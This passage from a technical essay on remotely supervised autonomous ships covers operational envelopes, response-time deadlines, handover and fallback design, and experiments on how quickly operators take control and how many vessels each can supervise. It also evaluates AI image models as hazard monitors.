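As an example, Rødseth and colleagues wrote out part of an envelope for a round trip between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. They divided the trip into 20 legs and port operations, then grouped these into six types of situation. For each type, they specified whether the automation or the operator would be responsible for each of three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation), or whether the function would be inactive. The operator would be responsible for navigation in port and in dense traffic.

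These assignments must cover the entire envelope without overlapping, so that exactly one applies to each function in every possible state. A gap would be a situation no one had planned for, and an overlap could leave the operator and the automation each relying on the other.

### When several functions run at once

Each function has its own deadline. The automation might be able to navigate safely for an hour while a cooling pump gives it only five minutes. Rødseth and colleagues define the deadline of the whole ship as the smallest among its functions:

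T_DL (ship) = min [T_DL (navigation), T_DL (power), T_DL (stability), …]

Suppose the ship in the example develops a power fault just as it detects the other vessel, and an operator has to start dealing with the fault within 90 seconds. The ship's T_DL then falls from 220 to 90 seconds. The table also shows the effect of better sensors that detect the other vessel at 7 nautical miles.

| Situation | Navigation deadline | Power deadline | Ship's T_DL | Operator who needs 1 minute | Crew who need 20 minutes |
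|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 2 miles | 220 s | None | 220 s | In time | Too late |
| Detection at 7 miles | 1,220 s | None | 1,220 s | In time | In time |
| Detection at 2 miles, power fault | 220 s | 90 s | 90 s | In time, by 30 s | Too late |
| Detection at 7 miles, power fault | 1,220 s | 90 s | 90 s | In time, by 30 s | Too late |

The better sensors let the crew sleep as long as the machinery works, but they do not help with the power fault. The owner could extend the power deadline with, for example, an automatic standby generator. An owner who wants longer unattended periods therefore has to improve whichever function currently has the shortest deadline, which will often not be navigation. The fault also rules out slower operators ashore. Someone who needs two minutes could easily have handled the encounter, but would be 30 seconds too late for the fault.

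Taking the minimum is necessary but not always sufficient, because one operator may have to attend to several functions in turn. In the example, an operator who is ready after 60 seconds will begin with the power fault. To avoid the collision, the same operator has to start steering by 220 seconds, which leaves 160 seconds to restore power. If the repair takes four minutes, the operator will miss the steering deadline, even though T_DL was longer than T_MR for both functions. Steering first may not be possible if the rudder depends on the failing power supply. A centre could add a second person, like the engineer in MUNIN's plan, but then that person's response time matters too.

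### Can software recognise its own limits?

Constrained autonomy depends on the automation alerting a human operator before it reaches a situation it cannot handle. Rødseth wrote in 2018 that it was "not yet clear" how easily designers could identify and implement the necessary limits.

Some limits are straightforward. Rødseth suggested specifying the weather in which the sensors reliably identify objects of a given size, and restricting collision avoidance according to the number of other ships, their distance and the shape of the waterway. Fjørtoft and Rødseth give an example with three quantities: the visibility, how close another ship will come if both hold their course and speed, and how soon. Cameras, radar and the position signals that ships broadcast can supply all three, so the software only has to compare each with a threshold. Engineers can restrict the steering software to conditions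 in which they have tested it, even if it is a neural network whose abilities nobody can fully describe.

Setting the thresholds is harder than comparing numbers with them. Braga and Fjørtoft give a sample set for normal operation: wind below 10 knots, visibility above 3 nautical miles, current below 5 knots, T_MR below 20 seconds and T_DL below 30 seconds. The T_DL threshold is a maximum, but a safe design needs a minimum, since a ship with a five-second deadline would pass. The figures are best read as placeholders. They also show how little time such a scheme could leave operators, because one who needs a minute would respond too late for a 30-second deadline.

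A threshold also works only for dangers that the designers have identified. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that how to ensure a complete envelope was "still being researched". They also noted that a control system can model weather, visibility and coastline, but generally cannot predict what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. If the designers overlooked a chain of events, the calculation of T_DL omits it, and the calculated deadline may look comfortable while the ship is heading into danger.

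Researchers have since tried to build software that detects unfamiliar situations without a list. In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) trained a neural network on a vessel's normal motion to predict the next 60 seconds from the previous 60. A second network, also trained only on normal data, reconstructs each predicted state, and the system treats the state as abnormal if the reconstruction is poor. The researchers tested this on simulations of five vessels, two of them underwater craft, and added faulty position readings, rudder errors and sudden currents. Detection scores reached 99 per cent for several vessels.

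This is good evidence that software can detect when a ship is about to stop moving as it should. We can infer little from it about difficult traffic, where a ship can handle normally while heading for a collision. The sixty-second warning is also short. An alert operator is supposed to need about that long, so the rule would hold only if the ship remained safe for some time after entering the abnormal state.

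*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for hazards that depend on what an object means. A collision-avoidance system treats a buoy with a diver's flag as a small obstacle, but a sailor knows there may be people in the water. In the monitor, an AI model describes each camera image in one sentence, limited to what matters for navigation. A second model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, which the software compares with those for 1,000 ordinary scenes. If the new scene is not similar enough to any of them, the monitor raises an alert.

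They tried it on 100 ordinary images and ten that they had edited to show hazards such as a dock on fire, sheets of ice or floating containers. The monitor flagged all ten hazards and about 4 per cent of the ordinary images. But ten is a very small sample, and a monitor that missed one hazard in five would still catch all ten about once in nine attempts. Fires and ice are also easy to see. When Christensen and colleagues separately tested how well AI models understand such scenes, the models often misidentified a diver's flag or a distant person in the water as a buoy or background clutter. Newer models may well do better.

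False alarms may be the bigger obstacle to reducing staff. The monitor processes an image every one or two seconds. If each image independently had a 4 per cent chance of triggering an alert, the operator would get a false alarm every 25 to 50 seconds on average. In practice, successive images look alike, so the alarms would come in clusters, and the software could wait for several in a row before calling the operator. But even one false alarm an hour would be a thousand times the rate of unplanned calls in MUNIN's staffing plan. Christensen and colleagues could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more hazards.

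They also tested their system at sea on a five-metre vessel in Trondheim, but they raised the alert by hand, so the trial covered only what happens after an alert and not whether the vessel could detect that it needed one. They describe validating the monitor as future work. Christensen and colleagues quote a draft of IMO's MASS Code under which a system should nevertheless be able to detect whether it is still within its ODD.

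If the automation misses a hazard, constrained autonomy may be less safe than ordinary supervision. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) distinguishes five ways a hazard can play out on a remotely supervised ship. In three, the system detects the hazard; in another, only the operator does, and takes over manually; in the last, neither does. An operator who is free to do other work until alerted will rarely notice a hazard that the automation has missed. Many hazards that a watchful operator would have caught would then go unnoticed, so the automation has to be better at detecting hazards than it would need to be under ordinary supervision.

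### Does it make the operator's job easier?

Rødseth also thought it reasonable to expect that constrained autonomy would reduce the known problems of supervising automation. People who watch a machine that nearly always works become complacent, settle for adequate solutions and lose track of what is happening. If the automation reliably called them early enough, they would have time to study the situation and plan what to do. Rødseth added that neither he nor his team had studied this effect.

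More recent research mainly concerns T_MR. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments and surveys on how long people take to assume control and how performance suffers when one person supervises several vessels. To test Rødseth's expectation, researchers would have to compare operators who have watched a ship all along with operators called from another task, in the same emergencies. The result is hard to predict because operators called from another task are less likely to be bored or complacent, but start with no knowledge of the situation. They would depend heavily on the information in the alert and how much time is left when it sounds.

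## How does a ship hand a difficult situation to an operator?

The alert only starts the handover. Until an operator has reached the controls and understood the situation, the automation has to keep steering a ship that is close to its limits. It also needs a plan in case nobody responds.

### One handover, step by step

Rødseth and colleagues describe the handover sequence for a ship on a sheltered passage with an operator in a remote control centre. The ship's steering software has four states.

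| State | Who steers | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Operator | The operator transfers control to the software |
| Automatic navigation | Software | Traffic becomes too dense, and the software issues a request to intervene |
| Transfer of control | Software, while it waits | The operator takes control, or the response deadline passes |
| Fallback | Software, for instance by stopping and holding position | The operator takes control |

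Suppose an operator steers the ship out of port and then transfers control. The ship navigates automatically until the traffic thickens. The software then requests that an operator take over, but keeps steering. In the earlier head-on example, the operator has 220 seconds to take over. If nobody does so in that time, the ship stops and holds position until somebody does. Without the transfer state, a ship doing 6 knots would travel about 185 metres with nobody steering during the minute an operator might need to get ready.

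The takeover itself can also be gradual. On their test vessel in Trondheim, Christensen and colleagues blended the two sets of commands:

thrust = (1 − α) × automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

During the handover, α rises from 0 (automatic steering) to 1 (manual control). The joystick starts at half its full effect, so the operator can immediately push the vessel away from danger. The automation's share of control then fades out. If the signal drops during the transition, the automation regains full control.

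An operator may also take over without being asked. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes a "backup" operator, who follows the incoming information and decides whether to step in, from one who stands by until the system requests help. Constrained autonomy relies on the operator who waits for a request. A backup operator might take over needlessly or at the wrong moment.

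Control goes back to the automation only when the operator transfers it. Similarly, according to Rødseth's 2018 paper in the *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a ship recovering from a fallback will usually return to operator control first and to automatic control later. This lets a person check that the original problem has gone. It's also sensible to wait for some margin, because if the operator hands back control as soon as traffic drops to the permitted limit, the next vessel to appear will trigger another request. The settings need checking too, since an operator who has left the planned track to avoid a ferry may not want the software to steer straight back to it.

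### Situations assigned to people in advance

Designers can assign some situations to an operator before the ship sails. On the Orkanger–Trondheim route, Rødseth and colleagues assigned the operator navigation in port and in dense traffic, as well as berthing and leaving the berth, which includes control of the mooring and charging systems.

In traffic, the difficulty is predicting what the people steering the other ships will do. Rødseth and colleagues expect that ships will often need an operator, "to limit risk and liability", until the rules suit automation better or ships exchange more information about their intentions. Their argument is partly about who is responsible for a mistake. It does not show that an operator ashore would predict another ship's course any better than the automation would, although the operator can radio the other crew and ask what they intend to do.

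Port manoeuvres leave little room for error, but the people responsible for them don't always have to steer by hand. Yara Birkeland and several Norwegian ferries already dock automatically while a navigator watches. MUNIN's designers were more cautious and put a crew on board for the approach. In their procedure, the captain ashore agrees a time and meeting point with the boarding team by radio, and the centre hands over control only after confirming that the pilot on board is ready to take it.

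The sensor system in MUNIN's *Research in maritime autonomous systems* combines radar, ordinary and infrared cameras, and the position signals that ships broadcast. Its software has to determine whether an object is a danger or needs a closer look, which can be hard because a small floating object might be rubbish or a life raft. If the software cannot identify the object, an operator can look at the camera images.

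A failed sensor can turn an easy situation into one that needs an operator. Rødseth and colleagues therefore want the operational envelope to include the state of the ship's equipment as well as the weather and traffic. They compared guidelines from a national authority and five classification societies and found that several did not explicitly call for designers to document the equipment's state.

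Handovers for port calls are the easiest to organise because the centre knows from the voyage plan when the ship will arrive. An operator can be at the controls and familiar with the situation beforehand. The centre cannot predict when a sensor will fail or an unidentified object will appear, so the operator's response time matters in those cases.

### Escalation inside the control centre

MUNIN's centre sorted alerts by urgency. *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes a dashboard with a coloured flag on each of a ship's nine information panels. Green means normal operation. Yellow means the panel needs the operator's attention but may not require action. Red means the operator has to investigate and act immediately.

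The operator first tries to deal with the problem from the workstation. If that is not enough, the operator calls the supervisor, who can redistribute work among the staff and bring in the captain or the engineer. For precise manoeuvring, the captain moves to the situation room, which contains a replica of the ship's bridge, and the operator comes along to explain what has happened so far.

Somebody then has to watch the operator's other five ships. In the staffing plan Rødseth presented, the relief operator has a workstation for six ships and would be the natural choice. But the plan has one relief operator and one situation room for thirty ships, so two serious problems at once would already be hard to handle.

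The project's test scenarios show how far up an alert might go:

- **The uncrewed ship has to give way to another vessel.** The automation makes the manoeuvre, and the operator watches until the other vessel is clear.
- **Another vessel should give way but does not.** A red flag appears. The operator assesses the situation with the supervisor and takes remote control when appropriate.
- **A fuel injection pump develops a fault.** A yellow flag appears. The engineer analyses the fault, plans the maintenance and advises the captain, who decides what to do. The operator then carries out the decision.

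Escalation takes time because each new person has to learn what is going on. The timing rule depends on when the person who will steer is ready. If the operator needs 60 seconds to decide that the captain should take over, and the captain needs another 120 to reach the situation room and understand the problem, they have used 180 of the 220 seconds in the head-on example. A slowly developing engine fault can wait for an engineer's advice, but in a close encounter the operator at the desk has to be able to act alone.

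The situation room also had technical problems, which made this last step in the escalation one of the least proven. Its software rapidly simulates where the ship will go after a given rudder or engine command. This should help an operator who cannot feel the ship move and whose commands take effect about two seconds late. In MUNIN's trials, the software did not give operators the safe and exact control the project had hoped for. MacKinnon and colleagues attribute this mainly to the software's limited functions and to operators having too little time to learn how the ship handled.

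### Why stopping is not always safe

If nobody takes control in time, the ship enters a fallback state. DNV's guidance, as Rødseth's 2018 paper describes it, has two levels of fallback. In the first, a minimum risk condition, some systems still work and the ship may be able to recover, but it may be able to stay in that condition only for a limited time. The second is a last resort that the ship must be able to sustain until outside help arrives. It could be as basic as dropping the anchor or shutting down the engines, and the ship would probably need an operator's help to resume the voyage.

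Neither level applies to failures the designers provided for. If one generator stops and a standby generator starts as planned, the ship is still within its operational envelope.

Engineers often speak of machines that "fail to safe", such as a saw that stops when someone opens its guard. Rødseth prefers "minimum risk" because no state protects a ship from every hazard. A ship with its engines off drifts and cannot avoid other vessels. Holding position requires working thrusters and a reliable position signal, either of which may have just failed, and anchoring requires shallow enough water.

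Rødseth formally defines a last-resort state as one that the ship stays in no matter what happens next. Few real states meet that definition. An anchored ship, for example, can drag its anchor in a gale. It's better to treat the definition as a design goal under stated conditions.

The head-on example shows how little stopping may achieve. Suppose nobody responds and the uncrewed ship begins to stop after 220 seconds, when the other vessel is 0.9 nautical miles away. If the ship slows evenly over two minutes, it travels another 0.1 miles. The other vessel, still doing 12 knots, covers the remaining 0.8 miles in four minutes. If the uncrewed ship had kept going, they would have collided after three minutes, so stopping delays the collision by only one minute unless the other vessel turns.

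Large ships also need a long distance to stop. A manoeuvring display in MUNIN's summary gives a stopping distance of 2.4 nautical miles, which is further than the sensors in the head-on example could detect another ship. Such a ship might have to begin an emergency stop before its sensors detected anything, or its designers would have to choose another fallback, such as turning away. Rødseth expects ships to need several fallbacks for different problems, and the right one will depend on where the ship is and when.

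### When the link fails

Rødseth's 2014 presentation included a well-known list of mistaken assumptions about computer networks, starting with "The network is reliable." An uncrewed ship may issue a request to intervene that never reaches the shore.

In the four-state design, a broken link has the same effect as an absent operator. The software keeps steering, and the ship enters its fallback state if nobody has taken control by the deadline. MUNIN's design similarly has a "fail-to-safe" mode for emergencies in which the ship needs help from shore but cannot get it. The fallback may have to last longer after a broken link, because a failed antenna may stay out of action until someone reaches the ship, while an operator who was in another room may be back in two minutes. Meanwhile the centre may not know whether the ship has stopped, so it has to plan a recovery using the last report it received.

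A link can also fail when the ship does not need help. A strict reading of the timing rule would end unattended sailing as soon as the link failed, because no operator could respond within any time limit. MUNIN's ship would instead continue for as long as it safely could. This seems reasonable in mid-ocean, where short interruptions are likely and stopping for each one would create its own risks. The strict reading is safer near a coast, where the ship may need an operator within minutes.

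The worst moment to lose the link may be just after an operator has taken over, when the automation has gone idle. Christensen and colleagues' vessel returns to automatic control if the signal fails during the takeover, so either the operator or the automation is always steering. But the automation is then back in control of the same situation it was handing over, so it needs a fallback ready and should not simply resume the voyage.

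Rødseth suggests a second control centre in case the first stops working. That would help with a fire or power cut ashore, but not with a failure on the ship. Designers also have to look for any single failure that would both cut the link and create the need for help. A power failure on board, for instance, might disable both the antenna and the steering.

### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator gets ready

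Stopping can be the wrong choice, so Christensen and colleagues tested whether an AI model that interprets images could choose a better action for the time between the alert and the operator's takeover. They let the model choose only from a short list of manoeuvres because they were working from a 2024 draft of the MASS Code. Under that draft, an operator must be able to override the navigation system at any time, and the system may not change the voyage plan without approval.

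When an alert sounds, the software takes one picture from the forward camera and marks which parts of it are water. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that come within 40 pixels of anything other than water. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths on the picture, with zero meaning hold position. The model receives this picture and returns the number it chooses, with a few words on what the picture shows, what that implies and what to do. The vessel follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over. If the model gives no usable answer, the vessel holds position.

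The researchers collected 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards: a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, while an AI image editor added the fires and signs. They then ran 21 combinations of model and settings, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all from 2025 or earlier.

The first test measured how well the models understood the scenes. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a description written by a person. Half the score was for identifying the hazard, a quarter for its implications and a quarter for the proposed action. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.87, but took 30 seconds or more. The older GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds, so it is probably the better choice when an operator may be ready within a minute.

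Choosing a particular path was harder. At least 11 people looked at each picture, marked every option they considered acceptable and picked the best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of people marked it, and up to three options could count as best. The researchers compared the most successful model, a faster setting of GPT-5 that took about 16 seconds, with simple rules that don't depend on what the picture means. They ran the model three times on each scene and used the majority choice.

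| Method | Acceptable choice, out of 40 scenes | Among the best choices, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of three answers | 27 | 19 |
| Always hold position | 18 | 15 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 | 5 |

Holding position, the obvious fallback, was acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes. The researchers had picked unusual hazards, so it would probably be acceptable more often in everyday use. Still, the result supports Rødseth's view that a ship has no generally safe state.

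The model's advantage over the simple rules is less certain. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap. The researchers also selected the best of 21 combinations on the same scenes used for the comparison, which inflates the winner's score. The model chose an option that fell short of the 60 per cent mark in 13 scenes, about one in three, though newer models would probably improve on this. The rules were also much simpler than a real collision-avoidance system, so the study doesn't show that the model would beat one.

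Christensen and colleagues simulated what would happen next in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's choices had taken the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. Holding position left the distance unchanged. More than half of the model's gain came from a single scene, in which the vessel moved 19.5 metres further away. The vessel was slow, and it could not back away from a fire ahead of it because all the paths led forwards.

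Finally, they tried the whole sequence five times on the water with a diver's flag. The model took about 30 seconds to respond, after which the vessel followed the chosen path until an operator took control and brought it to the dock. The operators wanted a constant, clear indication of who was in control. They also preferred short phrases to dense text, and asked for warnings on the camera picture so they would not have to look back and forth between the picture and a map.

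In these trials the model chose only once per alert. The researchers recommend that a working system use a fast model and repeat the choice as the situation changes.

### An imagined accident in the Brevik strait

In 2018, before Yara Birkeland had sailed, Norwegian researchers wrote a fictional accident that tests nearly every part of the handover. It is set in the strait at Brevik, on the ship's route.

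A traffic controller in a tower beneath a bridge watches a child paddle a kayak slowly across a strait 200 metres wide. An oil tanker is approaching from one side and the autonomous Yara ship from the other, at 6 knots. Two water scooters race around the kayak and it capsizes. The tanker's crew slow down and turn to avoid the child, but they cannot reverse, and the turn will bring the tanker close to the Yara ship, which is not slowing down.

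The controller radios Yara's remote operator twice before getting an answer. The operator has been on a coffee break. By then the ship is about 100 metres from the kayak, or roughly half a minute away. The operator sees on the screens that the sun has blinded both cameras and the radar shows only the bridge. The story ends before the reader learns whether anyone is hurt.

The same researchers list six ways in which shared control between people and automation can fail. Most of them could apply here.

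| Type of failure | What goes wrong | In the Brevik story |
|---|---|---|
| Automation error | A fault or poor design affects a task assigned to the automation | The sun blinds the cameras, and the bridge hides everything else from the radar |
| Operator error | A person makes a mistake in a task assigned to people, perhaps because of fatigue or a poor display | The operator is away, which is an error if the strait required an operator at the controls |
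| Handover to the operator | It comes too late, or the operator does not understand the situation | The ship sends no alert, and the operator hears of the danger by radio |
| Unnecessary intervention | An operator interferes with automation that was coping | Does not occur |
| Handover to the automation | The operator activates it at the wrong time or with the wrong settings | Possible, if someone switched to automatic control too close to the strait |
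| Move to fallback | The ship enters fallback at the wrong time, or the fallback is itself dangerous | The ship does not slow down, though stopping might have left it in the tanker's way |

The operator took a coffee break, which constrained autonomy permits as long as the automation can raise an alert in time, but in this case it raised none. In the four-state design, the software would have stayed in automatic navigation throughout, so no deadline would have started and no fallback would have followed. An operator at the desk would have had the same useless pictures, but might have noticed the problem before the ship reached the strait.

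Some of this was predictable, since the bridge is on the chart and the sun's position is known for every minute of the year. Software could check whether glare has washed out a camera image and request help while the ship still has room to stop. Designers could also assign the whole strait to an operator in advance, so that the operator could not take a coffee break during the passage. The scooters and the capsized child are much harder to plan for. Christensen and colleagues' system would not have solved the problem, because it depends on a single camera and they did not test it in glare.

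Better automation could make the operator's job harder. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe expects that people who seldom need to intervene will lose their skills and their feel for the ship. The operator at Brevik had about half a minute to understand an overturned kayak, a turning tanker and two blinded cameras, and someone out of practice would need longer.

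## Can operators take over in time, and how many ships can each supervise?

In the Brevik story, the operator was on a coffee break. An operator who had spent the day at the desk watching a ship that never needed help might not have reacted much faster. The timing rule assumes that a person can be ready within T_MR whatever they were doing before. The evidence for this assumption comes from small experiments, captains' recollections and comparisons with cars.

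### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person steering a ship has to keep track of the traffic, but someone supervising an automatic ship can lose track for hours without consequence. Psychologists call this being "out of the loop". When the automation fails, supervisors who are out of the loop are slow to notice and perform worse after they take control.

*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) reviews the evidence, most of it from outside shipping. In 1950 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock that skipped a second at random intervals, and their performance dropped sharply after half an hour. Later experiments found that the more reliable the automation is, the fewer of its failures people detect. Making a ship's automation more reliable may therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the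 remaining failures. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley calls this the "automation conundrum".

Professional experience may not protect people from over-relying on automation. In a 1994 experiment by Riley, pilots over-relied on it more than students did, although the task had nothing to do with flying. Training aimed at the problem might help more. Pazouki and colleagues tested 12 people on a maritime task in 2018, and all but one of those without specific training missed a failure that triggered no alarm.

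On some ships, operators already supervise dynamic positioning systems, in which a computer uses the vessel's propellers and thrusters to hold it in place or on a set path. Hueting and Schraagen point out that these operators have no direct need to follow what every part of the system is doing until something fails, and may then find it hard to take over quickly.

The supervisor of a reliable uncrewed ship would have even less to do. Under MUNIN's plan, a person working eight-hour shifts would get an unplanned call roughly once a month.

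### Alerts instead of watching

Constrained autonomy is Rødseth and Wennersberg's answer to this problem, because it spares operators the continuous watching that people do badly.

An operator who is writing a maintenance report when an alert arrives knows nothing about the traffic around the ship that sent it. The alert therefore has to supply what the operator would have learned by watching, including which ship it concerns, what the problem is, what the automation is doing about it and how much time is left.

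Alarms on today's ships often fail to do this, according to captains. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 master mariners about times a junior officer had called them to the bridge. The researchers chose these calls because a captain in a cabin is in much the same position as an operator on call, since to the captain the ship has been running by itself until the phone rings.

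Thirty-seven captains rated the most stressful call they could remember. Of these, 27 considered the officer's handover effective and one considered it ineffective. For the bridge's automatic messages and alarms, 18 considered them effective and 11 ineffective. An uncrewed ship has no officer to explain the situation, so the operator would have to rely on the messages and alarms, which fewer captains found effective. The technician at Horten also relied on talking with the crews, which will end when they go ashore.

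Designers can probably improve on these alarms. Manufacturers built most of them to alert someone already on the bridge, not to brief someone new to the situation.

### Seconds or minutes?

Published figures for how long a takeover needs range from seconds to half an hour.

| Who takes over | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Car driver | 7 seconds may be enough | Experiments |
| Operator of a highly automated inland vessel | More than 20 seconds | Early experiments with simplified scenarios |
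| Operator in a remote control centre | Less than a minute | Researchers' judgement |
| Captain called to the bridge in an emergency | 2.9 minutes on average, up to 10 | Captains' own estimates |
| Captain called to the bridge for a routine matter | 6.1 minutes on average, up to 30 | Captains' own estimates |

Rødseth and Wennersberg based their figure for control centres partly on the result from driving, but they acknowledge that people come to understand a situation differently on a ship or in a control centre than in a car. A driver is already in the seat, with one road ahead and the steering wheel within reach, while an operator ashore may have to work out which of several ships needs attention, where it is and which other vessels matter. Seven seconds is therefore best treated as a minimum. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments on inland vessels that support this, in which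 takeovers lasted longer than 20 seconds even in simple situations.

The captains' figures are for a different task from the estimate of less than a minute, so the two need not conflict. Wróbel and colleagues asked how long captains needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Part of the 2.9 minutes is therefore probably spent walking to the bridge, which an operator already at a desk would not have to do. The researchers later write that the figures leave out the walk, but this does not fit the question they asked.

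Other differences make the operator's job harder. The captain hears a summary from a colleague who has followed events, knows the ship and has usually been in the same waters for hours, whereas the operator may have been thinking about another ship in another sea.

The slowest responses matter more than the averages because T_MR is a worst-case figure. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest answer was ten minutes. In five minutes, a container ship doing 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. More experienced captains did not report shorter times, so an owner cannot shorten the slowest responses just by hiring senior people.

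The 47 captains, a small sample, gave these estimates from memory. The estimates are most relevant to a ship whose crew rests on board while the automation keeps watch. Rødseth and Wennersberg allow 20 minutes for a sleeping crew, which looks reasonably cautious given that the longest estimate for an emergency was ten minutes, although some of the captains were presumably awake when called.

A T_MR of less than a minute is plausible for a control centre if the operator stays within a few steps of the desk. If operators may go to the canteen, T_MR has to include the walk back, and the captains' figures are a better guide. An owner who promises a one-minute response therefore has to restrict where operators go and what other work they do, which removes some of the freedom that alerts were meant to give them.

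The survey also gives some evidence that ships allow more time than cars. Captains recalled having 10.3 minutes on average to avert the danger in their most recent emergency. In the most stressful one, they had 8.1 minutes and used 3.1 of them to reach the bridge and understand the problem. However, collision avoidance was the most common reason for a stressful call, and the researchers suspect that officers had often called too late. Software with badly chosen limits could also call an operator too late.

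### A simulated ferry with a second boat coming

The most informative measurements come from NTNU's Shore Control Lab. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of 32 people, half qualified navigators and half regular video game players. They supervised a simulation of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

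The researchers designed an encounter that the automation would handle badly. The ferry detects a boat 40 metres away and slows to a stop to let it pass. This leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless the operator takes control.

The participants had watched the ferry for either 5 or 30 minutes when this happened. Some supervised one ferry in light traffic, others three ferries in heavy traffic. The hazard appeared either 20 or 60 seconds before the collision, with or without a warning from the system. The table shows how many participants took control before the collision.

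| Situation | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic, 20 seconds | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic, 20 seconds | 75% | 0% |
| One ferry, light traffic, 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic, 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The time available to take over made the biggest difference. With 60 seconds, everyone took control before the collision, even with three ferries and no warning. With 20 seconds, the warning mattered a great deal, especially for people whose attention was divided. This supports alerting operators and suggests that owners could assign more ships to each operator if they gave operators more time to respond. In open water, operators often have far more than 60 seconds.

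The percentages are imprecise because they come from few trials. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes what is apparently the same experiment and reports that each participant intervened twice. That makes 64 interventions, or about eight for each combination in the table. If about 32 of them had the 60-second limit and none came too late, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. Establishing a worst-case T_MR would take many more trials.

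Taking control before the collision is also a generous definition of success, because someone who pressed the button one second before impact would count as being in time despite having no chance of steering clear. The earlier calculation of T_DL included a separate 180 seconds for the manoeuvre. By that reasoning, the ferry's response deadline was shorter than 20 or 60 seconds.

Cheng and colleagues also checked how close the other boats were when the operator took control. They called a takeover adequate if both boats were more than 15.4 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. A boat doing 5 knots covers that distance in six seconds, so the standard is not strict. They estimated with a statistical model that only 69 per cent of takeovers were adequate when operators had 60 seconds, and 20 per cent when they had 20 seconds.

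Operators also often steered poorly after taking control. Of those given 60 seconds, only about a quarter to a third stayed more than 15.4 metres from both boats throughout. Ten trials ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three more did afterwards.

Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better. Owners should be careful about basing recruitment on this result, because steering a small ferry across a canal with a joystick is more like a video game than most of a captain's work is.

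Veitch and colleagues found that the length of the watch also had only minor effects on performance, although 30 minutes of monitoring did affect boredom. This is weak evidence against the out-of-the-loop problem, because the longer trials ended after half an hour, which is about when Mackworth's observers began to do badly. Participants in an experiment also expect something to happen, unlike an operator who has had weeks without an incident.

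The researchers required everyone to keep monitoring the screens, so nobody had to return from other work. The results therefore concern conventional supervision, with and without a warning. Under constrained autonomy, an operator may not have looked at the ship for an hour, and the results do not show how quickly that operator would understand the same encounter.

### Three, four or six vessels

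An operator supervising several ships must divide attention between them and avoid confusing their details. Cheng and colleagues compiled a list of possible human errors from earlier work, which includes giving a command to the wrong ship. In their simulator, operators of three ferries had to switch the main view between them and decide which needed help first.

People supervising three ferries did worse than people supervising one, but they also faced heavier traffic, with 15 boats on the canal instead of fewer than ten. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of extra ships from that of extra traffic. In practice the two may often occur together, since an operator with more ships has more encounters to follow.

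Arholm tested larger numbers of vessels at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with some navigation experience each monitored one, three or six vessels through four scenarios. The first was uneventful, to build their trust in the automation, and each of the others included an incident. Those monitoring three or six vessels reported less awareness of the situation and a higher workload than those monitoring one.

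Each group had four or five people, so the experiment can only suggest a pattern, and these results are the participants' own ratings. Arholm's conclusion was also about the screens rather than human limits. The screens, from the first version of MARIN's control centre, failed to support awareness of more than one vessel, and a better display might have narrowed the gap.

Arholm also looked at the origin of MUNIN's plan for six ships per operator. The operator was to spend five minutes actively checking each ship, then 30 minutes passively monitoring all of them, so each ship would get five minutes of close attention an hour. MUNIN's researchers did not explain how they had chosen or tested the number or the routine, and they marked the results as inconclusive.

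More encouraging evidence came in June 2026 from MEGURI 2040, Japan's programme for uncrewed ships. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026) describes an experiment in which an experienced captain supervised four vessels at once, using recorded navigation data and sound. The captain wore an eye tracker and a heart monitor. Mental workload remained stable across six scenarios, and where the captain looked depended on how congested the waters were.

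A recording does not respond to commands, however, so the captain could watch four vessels without having to intervene. Murai also concluded that the work requires experience of the ship and the sea area. The result may therefore apply less widely, because a captain who knows both will find four vessels easier to follow than an operator who has sailed on none of them.

### Has anyone shown that it works?

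In December 2025, Christensen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had published a demonstration of one operator robustly supervising several vessels in realistic conditions. They added that most control centres still assign one operator to one vessel.

Later evidence does not appear to change this. Murai's captain monitored four vessels, but only in a replay. The Horten trial that Workboat365 reported is the most realistic example so far because it involved three ships in service, but the technician supervised machinery, not navigation. Survey companies have centres that oversee several vessels at once, but that does not show how many each person supervises.

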